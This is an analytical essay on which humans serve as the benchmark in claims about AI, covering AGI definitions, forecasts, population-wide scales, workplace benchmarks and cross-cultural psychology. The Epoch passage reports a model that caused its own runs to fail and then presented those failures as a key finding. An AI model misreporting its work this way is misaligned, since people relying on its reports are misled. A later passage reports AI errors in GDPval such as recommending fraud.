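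The general levels are also harder to reach than their names suggest, because each task has a different comparison group of skilled adults. A Competent general AI would have to match the median translator at translation, the median tax adviser at tax, and so on through most non-physical tasks. No single person could do this if the tasks included many professional skills. Morris and colleagues do not specify the full set of tasks, so it is hard to say how far their "Competent" level exceeds any individual's abilities.

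### Adults who finished school

Three of the same researchers worked on the company's 2026 framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which compares AI with a different group of people. It proposes testing AI systems on ten mental faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition, and comparing them with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of a US high-school degree. The researchers wanted a broad sample, but they limited it by age and education because they also wanted to know how systems would do in real situations, which often require knowledge that people acquire by adulthood and through schooling.

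Nearly every adult has some memory and attention, so limiting the sample to people with these skills would change little. The schooling requirement could matter more, because in a country where most adults left school early, a "representative" sample would leave out most of the population.

Under this framework, a system gets a percentile for each faculty. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. The researchers considered a stronger test, matching the best person in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. In a sample of 1,000 people, the 99th percentile is about the tenth-best score. Simple counting gives roughly 95% confidence that the population's 99th percentile lies between the fourth-best and seventeenth-best scores. No such calculation can put an upper limit on the population's best score, because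 the sample gives only a lower limit for it.

Far fewer than half of people score above the median on all ten faculties. The framework describes a system that does so as matching at least half of the sample, which is true of each faculty separately, but the system may beat a different half on each one. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. The real share is higher because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

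Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) chose a similar person in *A Definition of AGI*, which defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the range and level of mental ability of a "well-educated adult". They divide ability into ten equally weighted areas, based on a theory that psychologists use to design intelligence tests. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Each score is the share of tasks the model can do, so GPT-5's result doesn't mean that it beat 57% of educated adults.

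Hendrycks and colleagues reject the composite person implied by the DeepMind levels. Their standard covers abilities that educated individuals often have, not "a superhuman aggregate" of everything such people know between them. Their sample questions seem to depart from this sensible aim. One asks for the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, another for the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Many well-educated adults would miss at least one of these, so a full score may still require more knowledge than a typical educated adult has.

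### The "humans" in OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", but doesn't specify which humans. Morris and colleagues think this definition best fits their Exceptional level, which would mean outperforming 99% of the people who can do each job. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* reads it as a comparison with the human worker in each occupation, and criticises it for not specifying quality, supervision, cost or time. A system that did slightly better than the typical worker in most jobs might count as AGI under the second reading but would not under the first.

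OpenAI has since published principles that put less weight on AGI, according to heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). But other writers still use the charter's definition, and they use "superintelligence" just as loosely. The website *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* defines AGI as performing like the median human and superintelligence as performing like an expert in practically any field. Morris and colleagues reserve "superintelligence" for a general system that outperforms all humans, so an AI could be superintelligent by the website's definition and still be two levels short of it by theirs.

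*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that this looseness lets people who announce AGI choose a favourable comparison group. The paper grades several kinds of definition on how precisely they specify the comparison, giving "low" to general claims of better-than-human performance, "partial" to the charter and the DeepMind levels, and "high" to the well-educated adult. The last grade seems generous, since "well-educated" could mean a school certificate or a doctorate. The grades are one author's judgments, and nobody else has repeated the grading yet.

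A better argument in the same paper concerns an imaginary but familiar claim, that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. The systems of 2025 could pass if outperforming the adult on many separate tasks is enough, but they fail if AGI has to match the adult in every area, as Hendrycks and colleagues require, because they lack long-term memory. Since the adult is the same in both cases, naming the comparison group still leaves a claimant free to choose favourable tasks, which can help the claim as much as choosing favourable people.

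Fixing the definition in advance prevents some of this. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) announced AGI using a definition that the consultancy had published 13 months earlier. But the first stage of that definition, called "competent AGI", covers systems that are effective "within a specific domain and under close supervision". For Morris and colleagues at DeepMind, a Competent AGI matches the median skilled adult on most tasks, so a reader who knew the term from their paper would badly misunderstand the announcement.

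### Forecasts about different people

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive also compare AI with different humans, which makes their dates hard to compare. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters about a system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

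A footnote to the same article describes the milestone differently, as the year in which AI exceeds "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. One professional in ten is above the 90th percentile, so a system could meet the first standard and still perform worse than many people.

The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, consistently compares AI with the best humans. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes an AI that can at least match the best human experts in almost any kind of mental work. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35–65% chance in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI *better* than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. They also expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would rather have only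 AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

All else equal, an AI that beats top experts should arrive later than one that beats the 90th-percentile professional. Yet the AI Futures Project gives its harder milestone about even odds of arriving by a date some twenty years before the panel's median. The two groups therefore disagree by more than their dates suggest, though the extra disagreement may not be large. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab estimates that models take about two years to go from the level of domain experts to that of top performers on technical benchmarks, so changing the standard from one to the other would move the date by about that much.

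Other parts of the definitions have the opposite effect. The panel's milestone has a cost limit and covers every occupation, while Lifland and colleagues require only "virtually all" tasks. They also made their forecast six months after the panel, following a new estimate that Anthropic's AI progress had reached about twice its historical rate. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites an older expert survey which suggests that such wording can matter more than the choice of people. The survey asked two questions about replacing human workers. The median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

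### Levels based on the whole of humanity

Researchers could use one scale that covers everybody instead of choosing a group of people for each claim. Romero and colleagues propose giving each question the level L = −log_B(p), where p is the share of the world's population who would answer it correctly and B is the base of the logarithm. With a base of ten, a question that half of humanity can answer has a level of about 0.3.

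They began with questions for which they had one group's results. In one from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, pupils had to work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and 19% got it right. The researchers gave a language model the question, the 19% figure and a description of the pupils. They asked it to estimate what share of the world's population would answer correctly, taking into account schooling, forgetting, age and health.

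Nobody can check the answer directly, so Romero and colleagues tested the method on a smaller problem. They gave a model the results of one subgroup, such as the women or the pupils of one country, and asked it to estimate the success rate of everyone who took the test. On ICAR, a set of reasoning puzzles, five models were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. This was better than assuming that everyone did as well as the subgroup, which gave an average error of 6.8 points.

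On TIMSS, an international school test of mathematics and science, the models' estimates were off by 12 to 16 points, while the unadjusted scores were off by 12.9. The unadjusted scores also showed more accurately which questions were harder, with a correlation of 0.83 with the true success rates, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for the models. The comparison is only approximate because the unadjusted scores are averages across countries, but it gives little reason to trust the models with a test as varied as TIMSS.

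The models did worst with countries that are culturally distant from the English-speaking world. The correlation was 0.59 for a cluster of countries that included the United States, England and Australia. It was 0.02 for a cluster that included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia, so the estimates there showed almost nothing about which questions were hard. Even if the method fails predictably, as Romero and colleagues think this pattern suggests, a world scale above all needs good estimates for people outside the English-speaking countries, who make up most of humanity. The researchers also warn that the scale could turn one culture's schooling into the standard of difficulty.

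The models also gave different estimates for humanity. On the ICAR questions, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates differed from the test-takers' real scores by 17 points on average and Grok 3's by 34, so at least one model's estimates for humanity must be far off.

The logarithm makes such errors less serious for common skills. If the true share is 50% and a model estimates 25%, the level rises only from 0.3 to 0.6. For rare skills, even a small error can change the level more. If the true share is 1% and the model estimates 4%, the level falls from 2 to 1.4. The validation gives average errors in percentage points, so it doesn't show how well the method works for the rare skills that matter most in claims about superhuman AI.

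Romero and colleagues acknowledge another odd effect of using all of humanity. Humanity includes babies and people with dementia, so "human-level" may be easier for an AI to reach than the level of healthy, educated adults. They reply that the group used to set the unit hardly matters. A unit of length based on the average human foot could still measure anybody's feet, or a table. The arithmetic supports this. If a tenth of humanity would fail every question, leaving those people out would lower every level by only 0.05, and the drop would be 0.3 if the people failing and left out were half of humanity.

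A bigger problem is that a level did not mean the same thing for every ability. The scale builds on an earlier set of written descriptions, which a language model used to assign each question a level from 0 to 5 or above. Each level up was supposed to cut the number of people who succeed to a tenth. Romero and colleagues estimate that one level up cuts it to about a fifth for general knowledge, about a thirty-second for the length of the task, and only about two thirds for comprehension. An AI at level 3 in both knowledge and comprehension would therefore have had knowledge much rarer among people than its comprehension. To correct this, Romero and colleagues propose replacing ten with a separate base for each ability, though the new bases depend on the same language-model estimates of what humanity can do.

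### Human groups entered as if they were models

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab avoided guessing about humanity by using only published human scores. It applied the Rosetta Stone method to groups of people as well as models. The method gives each group or model one number for capability and each benchmark one number for difficulty, and fits these numbers to the known scores. A high score on a difficult benchmark implies high capability.

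| Group | Scores used for technical and scientific tests | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|
| Average humans | MMLU 34.5%, TriviaQA 79.7%, ScienceQA 88.4% | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalists | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, MATH 40%, OSWorld 72.4%, GSM8K 96.8% | 1.54 |
| Domain experts | GPQA Diamond 69.7% and 81.2%, MMLU 89.8% | 2.54 |
| Committees of experts | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% | 2.97 |
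| Top performers | MATH 90%, GeoBench 90% | 4.53 |

The order looks right, but the groups rarely took the same test. Average humans and skilled generalists have no test in common, and the committees share none with any other group. The method can still compare the groups because AI models took all these tests, and their results link the tests to one another. This works only if tests that are hard for models are also hard for people.

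That assumption fails for common-sense tests, which is why average humans outranked both the skilled generalists and the domain experts when the Lab included those tests. To see how this can happen, suppose that a group's score on a test is 1 / (1 + e^(D − C)), where C is the group's capability and D is the test's difficulty. In this made-up example, models do badly on a common-sense test, so it gets a difficulty of 3, and they do better on a science test, which gets 2. Average people take only the common-sense test and score 90%, which gives them a capability of 5.2. Experts take only the science test and score 80%, which gives them 3.4. The experts rank lower even though they would probably have scored at least 90% on the common-sense test too.

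The Lab tested this explanation by adding its own guesses for some of the missing scores. Most of the expert groups then moved back above average humans, although average humans still ranked higher than they should. The Lab suspects that the remaining problem is also missing data, because it had no scores for average people on the hardest benchmarks. Another possible cause is that ability is measured with a single number. A person who can solve doctoral-level chemistry problems can nearly always answer a common-sense question, but a model may solve the chemistry problems and get the common-sense question wrong. The Lab is working on a version with several kinds of difficulty.

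Leaving out the common-sense tests is defensible if the result applies only to technical and scientific skills, as the Lab says it does. Even then, several of the scores are poor measures of the groups they represent. The crowdworkers' 34.5% on MMLU is far below the 57% or more that other people without special expertise later achieved. Using a higher figure would raise the average human level and might move the date when models passed it to after 2022. The experts' 89.8% on the same test is only an estimate. Both MATH scores are for the full set of problems, but the Lab entered them for the hardest ones, which overstates how well people did on those.

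The committ.ees' level is the least reliable. Their 35% on FrontierMath counts every problem that at least one team solved, and their 79.6% on PRBench Finance, a test of professional reasoning, is the rate at which experts agreed with each other. Neither score comes from a committee taking a test together, so the finding that GPT-5 was slightly below a committee of experts means very little.

A common scale makes it harder to exploit the word "human". Anyone who uses one to claim that an AI is human-level has to point to a number, and readers can check which people score near it. Readers must still decide whether those people are the right comparison for the claim. Building the scale also involves choices about people that are easier to overlook than a label on a chart. The Lab's choice of which tests to leave out determined whether experts ranked above average people. Romero and colleagues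 had language models estimate how most of humanity would do.

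## Whose work should economic claims use as the standard?

An employer deciding whether to give a task to AI has to compare the AI with whoever would otherwise do the work. A café owner who wants a new menu might pay a freelance designer $200. She would never hire the creative director of a large advertising agency, so it makes no difference to her whether AI can beat that person. This suggests that claims about jobs, wages and productivity should compare AI with the person the employer would otherwise hire, at the price the employer would pay and with the tools that person normally uses. This standard would also give a definite meaning to "humans" in OpenAI's charter, which would then refer to a different group for each kind of work.

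The standard includes price because employers often choose slightly worse work that costs much less. It also includes tools because a designer or accountant who starts a job in late 2026 will probably use AI too, so an experiment that bars people from using AI may measure a kind of worker that few firms still employ.

### Senior professionals and freelancers

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared AI with experienced professionals doing their own kind of work. Professionals in 44 mostly digital occupations turned pieces of their past work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request and a finished product. For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by people and models, spending over an hour on each comparison. They judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in October 2025, to be as good as or better than the professional's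 47.6% of the time.

That is a little further from parity than it looks, because ties count in the model's favour. If judges call 10% of pairs a tie, two equally good workers will each win or tie 55% of the time. Judging was also partly a matter of taste, since two experts comparing the same pair agreed only 71% of the time. Models have improved a good deal since then, and by February 2026 there were headlines that GPT-5.2 had reached expert parity on GDPval, according to gu-log's *An Epoch AI Researcher Tested It* (2026).

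The professionals in GDPval were senior. OpenAI required at least four years' experience and a record of promotion and management, and the average was 14 years. Many companies would give a seven-hour task, the average length in GDPval, to someone cheaper, so a model could lose to GDPval's professionals and still do better than the person a company would have used. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated what each task was worth by multiplying the hours by the median wage in the occupation, although someone with 14 years' experience and a management record would usually earn more than that.

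*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to comparing AI with the person who would be hired, because most of its 240 projects are jobs that freelancers had sold to clients. The projects include architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A project counts as automated only if the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best AI agent automated 2.5% of the projects. By mid-2026, the best agents still succeeded less than 5% of the time, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*.

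The two results came out in the same month, and the choice of workers can't explain the large gap between them, because AI did much better against GDPval's senior professionals than against freelancers who charged about $22 an hour. The gap must come mostly from the work. The freelance projects took 29 hours on average and often called for animation, audio or 3D models, while GDPval's tasks relied more on documents, slides and spreadsheets. Anyone making an economic claim therefore has to name both the worker and the part of the worker's job that the test covers.

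Mazeika and colleagues also calculate how much the total cost of the projects would fall if clients used the cheapest method that did each one properly. AI lowers this total only where its work is both acceptable and cheaper, which is almost exactly the would-be-hired standard. The result can differ a lot from the share of projects that AI completes. For example, if an agent completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%, and freelancers had charged $100 for each, the total of about $144,000 would fall by only 0.4%, even if the agent's work were free.

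This measure gives AI no credit for work that is slightly worse than the freelancer's, however cheap it is. The café owner might accept a plainer menu for $2. An MIT study described in Fortune (2026) found that how much work AI can do depends heavily on how good the work has to be. The study rated AI's work from 1 to 9, where 7 meant "minimally sufficient", or usable without edits. In late 2025, models reached a 7 on about 65% of tasks, but their chance of a 9, or "superior", never exceeded 50%.

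### Twelve licensed accountants

Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to help build tests and training data for AI, announced in October 2026 that AI now outperforms junior accountants. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, reports that Mercor had 12 accountants work through four month-end closes, which involved finding the right numbers in a company's files, doing the calculations and filling in a table. The accountants scored 37% on average, and most of their attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and took less than ten minutes each time.

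The 12 accountants were all licensed and had about five and a half years' experience on average, so "junior" may be too modest a label. The task writers had expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%, and the group scored about what they expected of juniors, but nobody tested mid-level or senior accountants for comparison. The lack of those results would have mattered more a year earlier. OpenAI's o3 passed the 12 accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5, released that August, scored about 69%, already above the 55% expected of a mid-level accountant.

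Twelve people are too few to show how most accountants would do, but even the best of them lost to Claude, so a larger sample of similar people would probably not have changed the result. The choice of tasks is a more serious problem. Mercor originally designed them to defeat AI models, then simplified them for the study. They contained hidden requirements that built on one another, so a person who overlooked one number could score very low. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no previous knowledge of the company's books. Barton says the tasks tested what AI is best at and left out much of an accountant's job, such as talking to clients. Mercor sells benchmarks and data to the companies that build these models, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, although publishing those caveats counts in its favour.

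Claude would probably still be cheaper per correct item than better accountants. Mercor estimates that each correct item cost $10.35 when an accountant produced it and $0.21 when Claude did. If a senior accountant took just as long, scored 100% instead of 37%, and earned twice as much, each correct item would cost about $7.66 (10.35 × 0.37 × 2), still 36 times Claude's cost.

The accountants worked without AI, which makes them an odd stand-in for the people a firm would hire today. Mercor had set out to measure how much better accountants do with AI than without it, but gave up because the models already had perfect scores on their own, so a person could add nothing. This may be the study's most useful finding for an employer, because it means that on these tasks, an accountant who uses Claude would be worth paying only to check its work, or for the parts of the job that Mercor did not test.

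### An employee's standard and a contractor's

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would reject or revise such work from a person. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

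In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported in November that none of six newer models met Epoch's standard for employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

A model that fails an employee's standard might still meet a lower one. Suppose it did one of the tasks as well as a contractor whom Epoch could hire. It could then replace a person at that task if Epoch normally used contractors for it, but not if Epoch needed an employee's quality. Many organisations buy both kinds of work, so a single "human level" for a task can be misleading even within one of them.

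The models also fail partly because of which tasks Epoch keeps in its test. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks once AI can do them, models will always fail most of what remains, however much of the staff's work they have taken over.

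### Task length in contractors' time and in maintainers' time

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. The length is the time that a skilled person takes, not the time the AI takes. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed professionals on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, ran each model on the same tasks about eight times, and fitted this curve:

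chance of success = σ((log h − log t) × β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, β is how steeply the model's success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success, so h is called its 50% time horizon. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the paper, had a horizon of 110 minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, gives the older GPT-4 a horizon of 4 minutes. It also finds that the time a person needs is a good guide overall to which of these tasks are hard for AI, though the pattern has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes.

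The people METR timed had about five years' experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, but they were seeing each task for the first time. To find out how much this mattered, Kwa and colleagues took a few real problems from one of METR's own software projects. They compared the time contractors needed to fix them with the time needed by the project's maintainers, the staff who look after the code and know it well.

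| Problem | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score (1 = ready to use) | Ratio | Extra minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 | 16 | 76 |
| Issue 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 | 5.7 | 93 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 | 14 | 64 |
| Issue 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 | 18.6 | 88 |

Kwa and colleagues report that the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The lowest ratio comes from a contractor whose solution still needed changes before anyone could use it, so the true ratio for that problem is probably higher. Three AI models also tried these problems. They succeeded about as often as METR would expect from the contractors' times, but less often than the maintainers' times suggest. Issue 11, for instance, only required adding simple comments to ten files, but none of the models completed it in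 about 30 attempts.

A model's horizon can be much shorter when tasks are timed with people who know the project instead of people new to it. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, based on newcomers' times. If people who know the project are k times as fast on every task, then every task time t in the formula is divided by k, and so is the horizon h. The horizon falls to about 2 hours 24 minutes with k = 5 and 40 minutes with k = 18.

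The gap may not be a constant multiple, though. In all four rows, the contractor took between 64 and 93 minutes longer than the maintainer, about 80 on average, whether the maintainer needed 5 minutes or 20. That could be roughly the time a newcomer needs to find their way around the code. If newcomers lose about 80 minutes on every task, however long it is, the swap hardly matters for a model with a long horizon:

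| Model | Horizon in newcomers' time | If insiders are 5 times as fast | If insiders are 18 times as fast | If newcomers lose 80 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 110 minutes | 22 minutes | 6 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 2 hours 24 minutes | 40 minutes | 10 hours 40 minutes |

Four problems are too few to show whether the gap between insiders and newcomers is a fixed amount of time or a constant multiple. On a large project, knowing the code probably saves time repeatedly, so a fixed 80 minutes is likely to be too little for a 12-hour task. If the gap is a constant multiple, the date when models reach a given horizon also depends on which group is the standard. According to Metavert, METR currently estimates that horizons double about every 129 days. At that rate, models would reach an eight-hour horizon measured in insiders' time 10 to 18 months after they reached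 one measured in newcomers' time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sensibly recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer, not for an experienced person who already knows the project. METR's figures can therefore support economic claims more or less as they stand when a company would otherwise hire a freelancer, but not when its own maintainer would do the job.

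The maintainer's speed also affects whether AI is worth trying, because somebody has to check its work. Suppose a person can do a task in t minutes, or can spend r minutes checking an AI's attempt and do the task only if the attempt is no good. If the AI's success rate is p, trying it first takes r + (1 − p) × t minutes on average, which is less than t only when p is greater than r / t. METR's maintainers needed about 3.5 minutes to check an attempt, so the AI would have to succeed more than 70% of the time to save them time on a 5-minute fix, and more than 17.5% of the time on a 20-minute fix. A contractor who needs 81 minutes for the fix that takes a maintainer 5, and 8 minutes to check an attempt, would save time if the AI succeeded 10% of the time. This calculation ignores the price of the AI and assumes that the checker never approves a bad attempt.

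### What else firms pay for

A comparison of average quality can miss differences in reliability. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the length at which they succeed half the time, called the 50% horizon. People fail too. Only 286 of about 460 human attempts at one set of METR's tasks succeeded, and by the method METR uses for models, people's 50% horizon was about an hour and a half, which is shorter than o3's. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low because their payment scheme encouraged people to give up early on hard tasks and move on to easier ones.

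Employers also care about how a worker fails. The economics podcast Justified Posteriors pointed out that 2.7% of AI's losses in GDPval involved a catastrophic error, such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud. A model that loses half its comparisons would therefore make such an error on about one task in 75. A human professional who made such mistakes that often would soon be fired. The human rate hasn't been measured, but an employer would have good reason to keep a person checking the work.

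Context is worth money as well, as the maintainers' times show. GDPval supplied all the background in the request, whereas people in ordinary jobs spend much of their time finding out what somebody wants. One of the podcast's hosts argues that a lot of knowledge work is social coordination, which AI can't take over just by writing the report. Brand and Burnham (2026) similarly argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would not imply that AI could automate whole professions, because the tasks are too self-contained.

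Firms also pay for accountability. A client can sue an accountant who signs false accounts, and a licensing board can stop that accountant from practising. An AI system has no licence to lose, so a firm that uses one still needs a person to take responsibility for its work, and that person will want time to read the work before signing it.

The person an employer would otherwise hire can still be the standard, but the comparison has to cover everything the employer would get from that person, including checking the work and taking responsibility for mistakes. Few benchmarks cover all of this, which is one reason AI can beat a worker on a test long before any employer would replace that worker with AI.

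### Beating the junior, the median worker or the senior

Comparing AI with the average worker can hide who is at risk. If a firm has eight juniors who would each score 50 on a test of their work and two seniors who would each score 90, the average is 58. An AI that scores 55 is below that average, but it scores higher than eight of the ten workers.

If AI beats only the junior accountants, the firm will most likely hire fewer of them. The seniors, who used to check the juniors' work, can check the AI's instead, and each senior can probably get more done. Seniors' pay may rise if lower prices lead clients to buy more work. A junior's pay for these tasks can't stay far above the cost of using AI and checking its work, so new accountants will have to earn their salaries by doing other work. The firm may regret hiring fewer juniors, because people usually become seniors by doing junior work first.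 But a trained junior can leave for a competitor, so no single firm has much reason to pay for the training.

An AI that beats the median worker at a task does not put half of the workers out of a job, partly because most jobs contain many tasks. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, observes that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs. Suppose AI takes over a task that fills 30% of everybody's time, at almost no cost. Each person can then produce up to 43% more (1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43). The firm needs 30% fewer hours of work if customers buy the same amount as before, but just as many hours if the lower price leads them to buy 43% more. The gap between weak and strong workers will probably shrink in the automated task, because anyone in the bottom half can use AI to perform above the median. Being good at that task will earn people less, while being good at the rest of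 the job may earn them more.

If AI beats senior workers at a task, nobody needs to hire a person for the quality of the work. People will still do the task where the law requires a person, where somebody has to know the client or take the blame, or where AI costs too much. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2, a very capable model, already costs too much to be worth using for many tasks. Where AI is cheap enough, the extra pay for experience in that task should mostly disappear, and the number of experts will no longer limit how much of the work gets done.

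Some of that extra output would be work nobody would have hired a senior to do. A corner shop doesn't employ a finance director, so it won't lay one off when AI can do the job. Without AI, the shop would go without that work, so AI can be useful to it well before it matches any professional. Barton compares this with cars, which are valuable because they move people at 60 miles an hour, something no employer ever asked a person to do on foot.

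## Which humans should scientific claims use?

A psychologist who wants to know whether a language model understands grammar should compare it with ordinary people, because the question is about an ability they have. If a mathematician wants to know whether the model can discover new theorems, the comparison should be with people who have looked for them, since nobody has found them yet. An employer can compare AI with the person who would otherwise do the work, but that standard doesn't help answer either of these questions.

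### The idealised human

Nearly all adults can follow a conversation, recognise a face and guess what someone else is thinking. If most adults fail a test of one of these abilities, a model's failure is no evidence that it lacks something people have. Researchers can only find out whether most adults fail a test by giving it to ordinary people.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues in his 2023 article *Black boxes or unflattering mirrors?* that critics of AI often compare neural networks with an idealised human who makes no mistakes. Critics complain, for example, that nobody can see how a network reaches its decisions, but people often give false explanations of their own choices. Critics also complain that networks find shortcuts instead of solving the problem, but students do the same when they learn to pass exams without learning the subject. Readers could make the same mistake with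 ARC-AGI-3, which calls its games 100% solvable by humans, although most people's attempts at the public ones failed. Buckner's argument shows that falling short of an idealised human is a bad reason to deny that a model has an ability, though the model may still lack it.

### Equal instructions can reverse a result

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argues that a comparison is fair only if both sides work under similar constraints. He distinguishes competence, which is what a person or machine is able to do, from performance, which is what it does on a particular test. Someone who knows arithmetic may still fail a test of it if the print is too small to read.

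One of his own experiments, with Zhenglong Zhou, used images that look meaningless to people but that a program confidently labels as some object. People would never have named the object unprompted. But when they, like the program, had to choose from a list of labels, they picked the program's label more often than chance. Some of the apparent difference between human and machine vision therefore came from how each had to answer.

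The distinction also applies to high scores. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) article on evaluating AI models notes that a model can succeed on a test without the ability the test is supposed to measure, for instance by using statistical patterns in the questions.

Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, showed in 2024 that giving people and language models unequal instructions can change which does better. He studied nested sentences such as "The keys that the man near the doors holds are old", where a reader has to connect "keys" with "are" and "man" with "holds". Earlier research had concluded that models handled such sentences less reliably than people, but the people had received instructions and substantial training on the task, while the models had received neither. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt, with much less content than the people's training,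 they did better than the people had, even on more deeply nested sentences. He also reanalysed the human results and found that people may initially have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences.

Researchers still disagree about what equal treatment requires. According to OECS, some want people and models to take identical tests, while others, including Lampinen, want tests suited to how each works. Identical wording is easy to check, but it can leave one side with much less information about the task than the other. It seems better to match the information each has, but this gives researchers more freedom, which they can misuse. If they rewrite the prompt until the model succeeds but give people only one set of instructions, they favour the model.

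### Mostly Western samples

Even a well-matched test can compare a model with unusual people. In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan reported in *The weirdest people in the world?* that 96% of psychology's research participants came from countries with 12% of the world's population. They called these societies WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). People from these societies are unusual even in how they see. In one illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. American students saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers in the Kalahari were barely fooled.

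Language models seem to have a similar skew. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Mohammad Atari, Henrich and colleagues gave a GPT model questions from the World Values Survey and compared its answers with those of people in 65 countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less the model's answers resembled those of people there (a correlation of −0.70).

Researchers who compare a model only with Westerners will overestimate how human it is if it resembles Westerners more than other people. Suppose a model's answers match the typical local answer on 80% of questions in WEIRD countries and 50% elsewhere. Researchers using a Western sample would find 80% agreement with "humans". If WEIRD countries have 12% of the world's people, researchers using a sample of all humanity would find about 54%.

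Yan Tao and colleagues found in 2024 that five OpenAI models gave answers close to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Asking the newer models to answer as a person from a particular country moved their answers closer to that country's for 71–81% of countries. How closely a model resembles one culture therefore depends partly on the prompt. These models are now old, and today's may be more or less skewed.

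The skew matters most for claims about values, moral judgment or styles of reasoning, which vary a lot between cultures. It probably matters less for claims about whether a model can follow an English sentence, where any fluent speakers are a suitable comparison. A study of only Americans can still be useful if its claims refer to "Americans" instead of "humans".

### Everyone who tried and failed

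A claim about discovery does not need a sample of people if the problem is open, meaning that nobody has solved it. The comparison group is then everyone who tried and failed, all with a score of zero.

Open problems can show that an AI system is ahead of people, but not that it is behind them. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Working alone, with $300 to spend on each problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, and four other AI systems solved none. The human score was 0% because the problems were all open, so GPT-6 Astra scored higher than people did, even though 3% would normally look far below human level.

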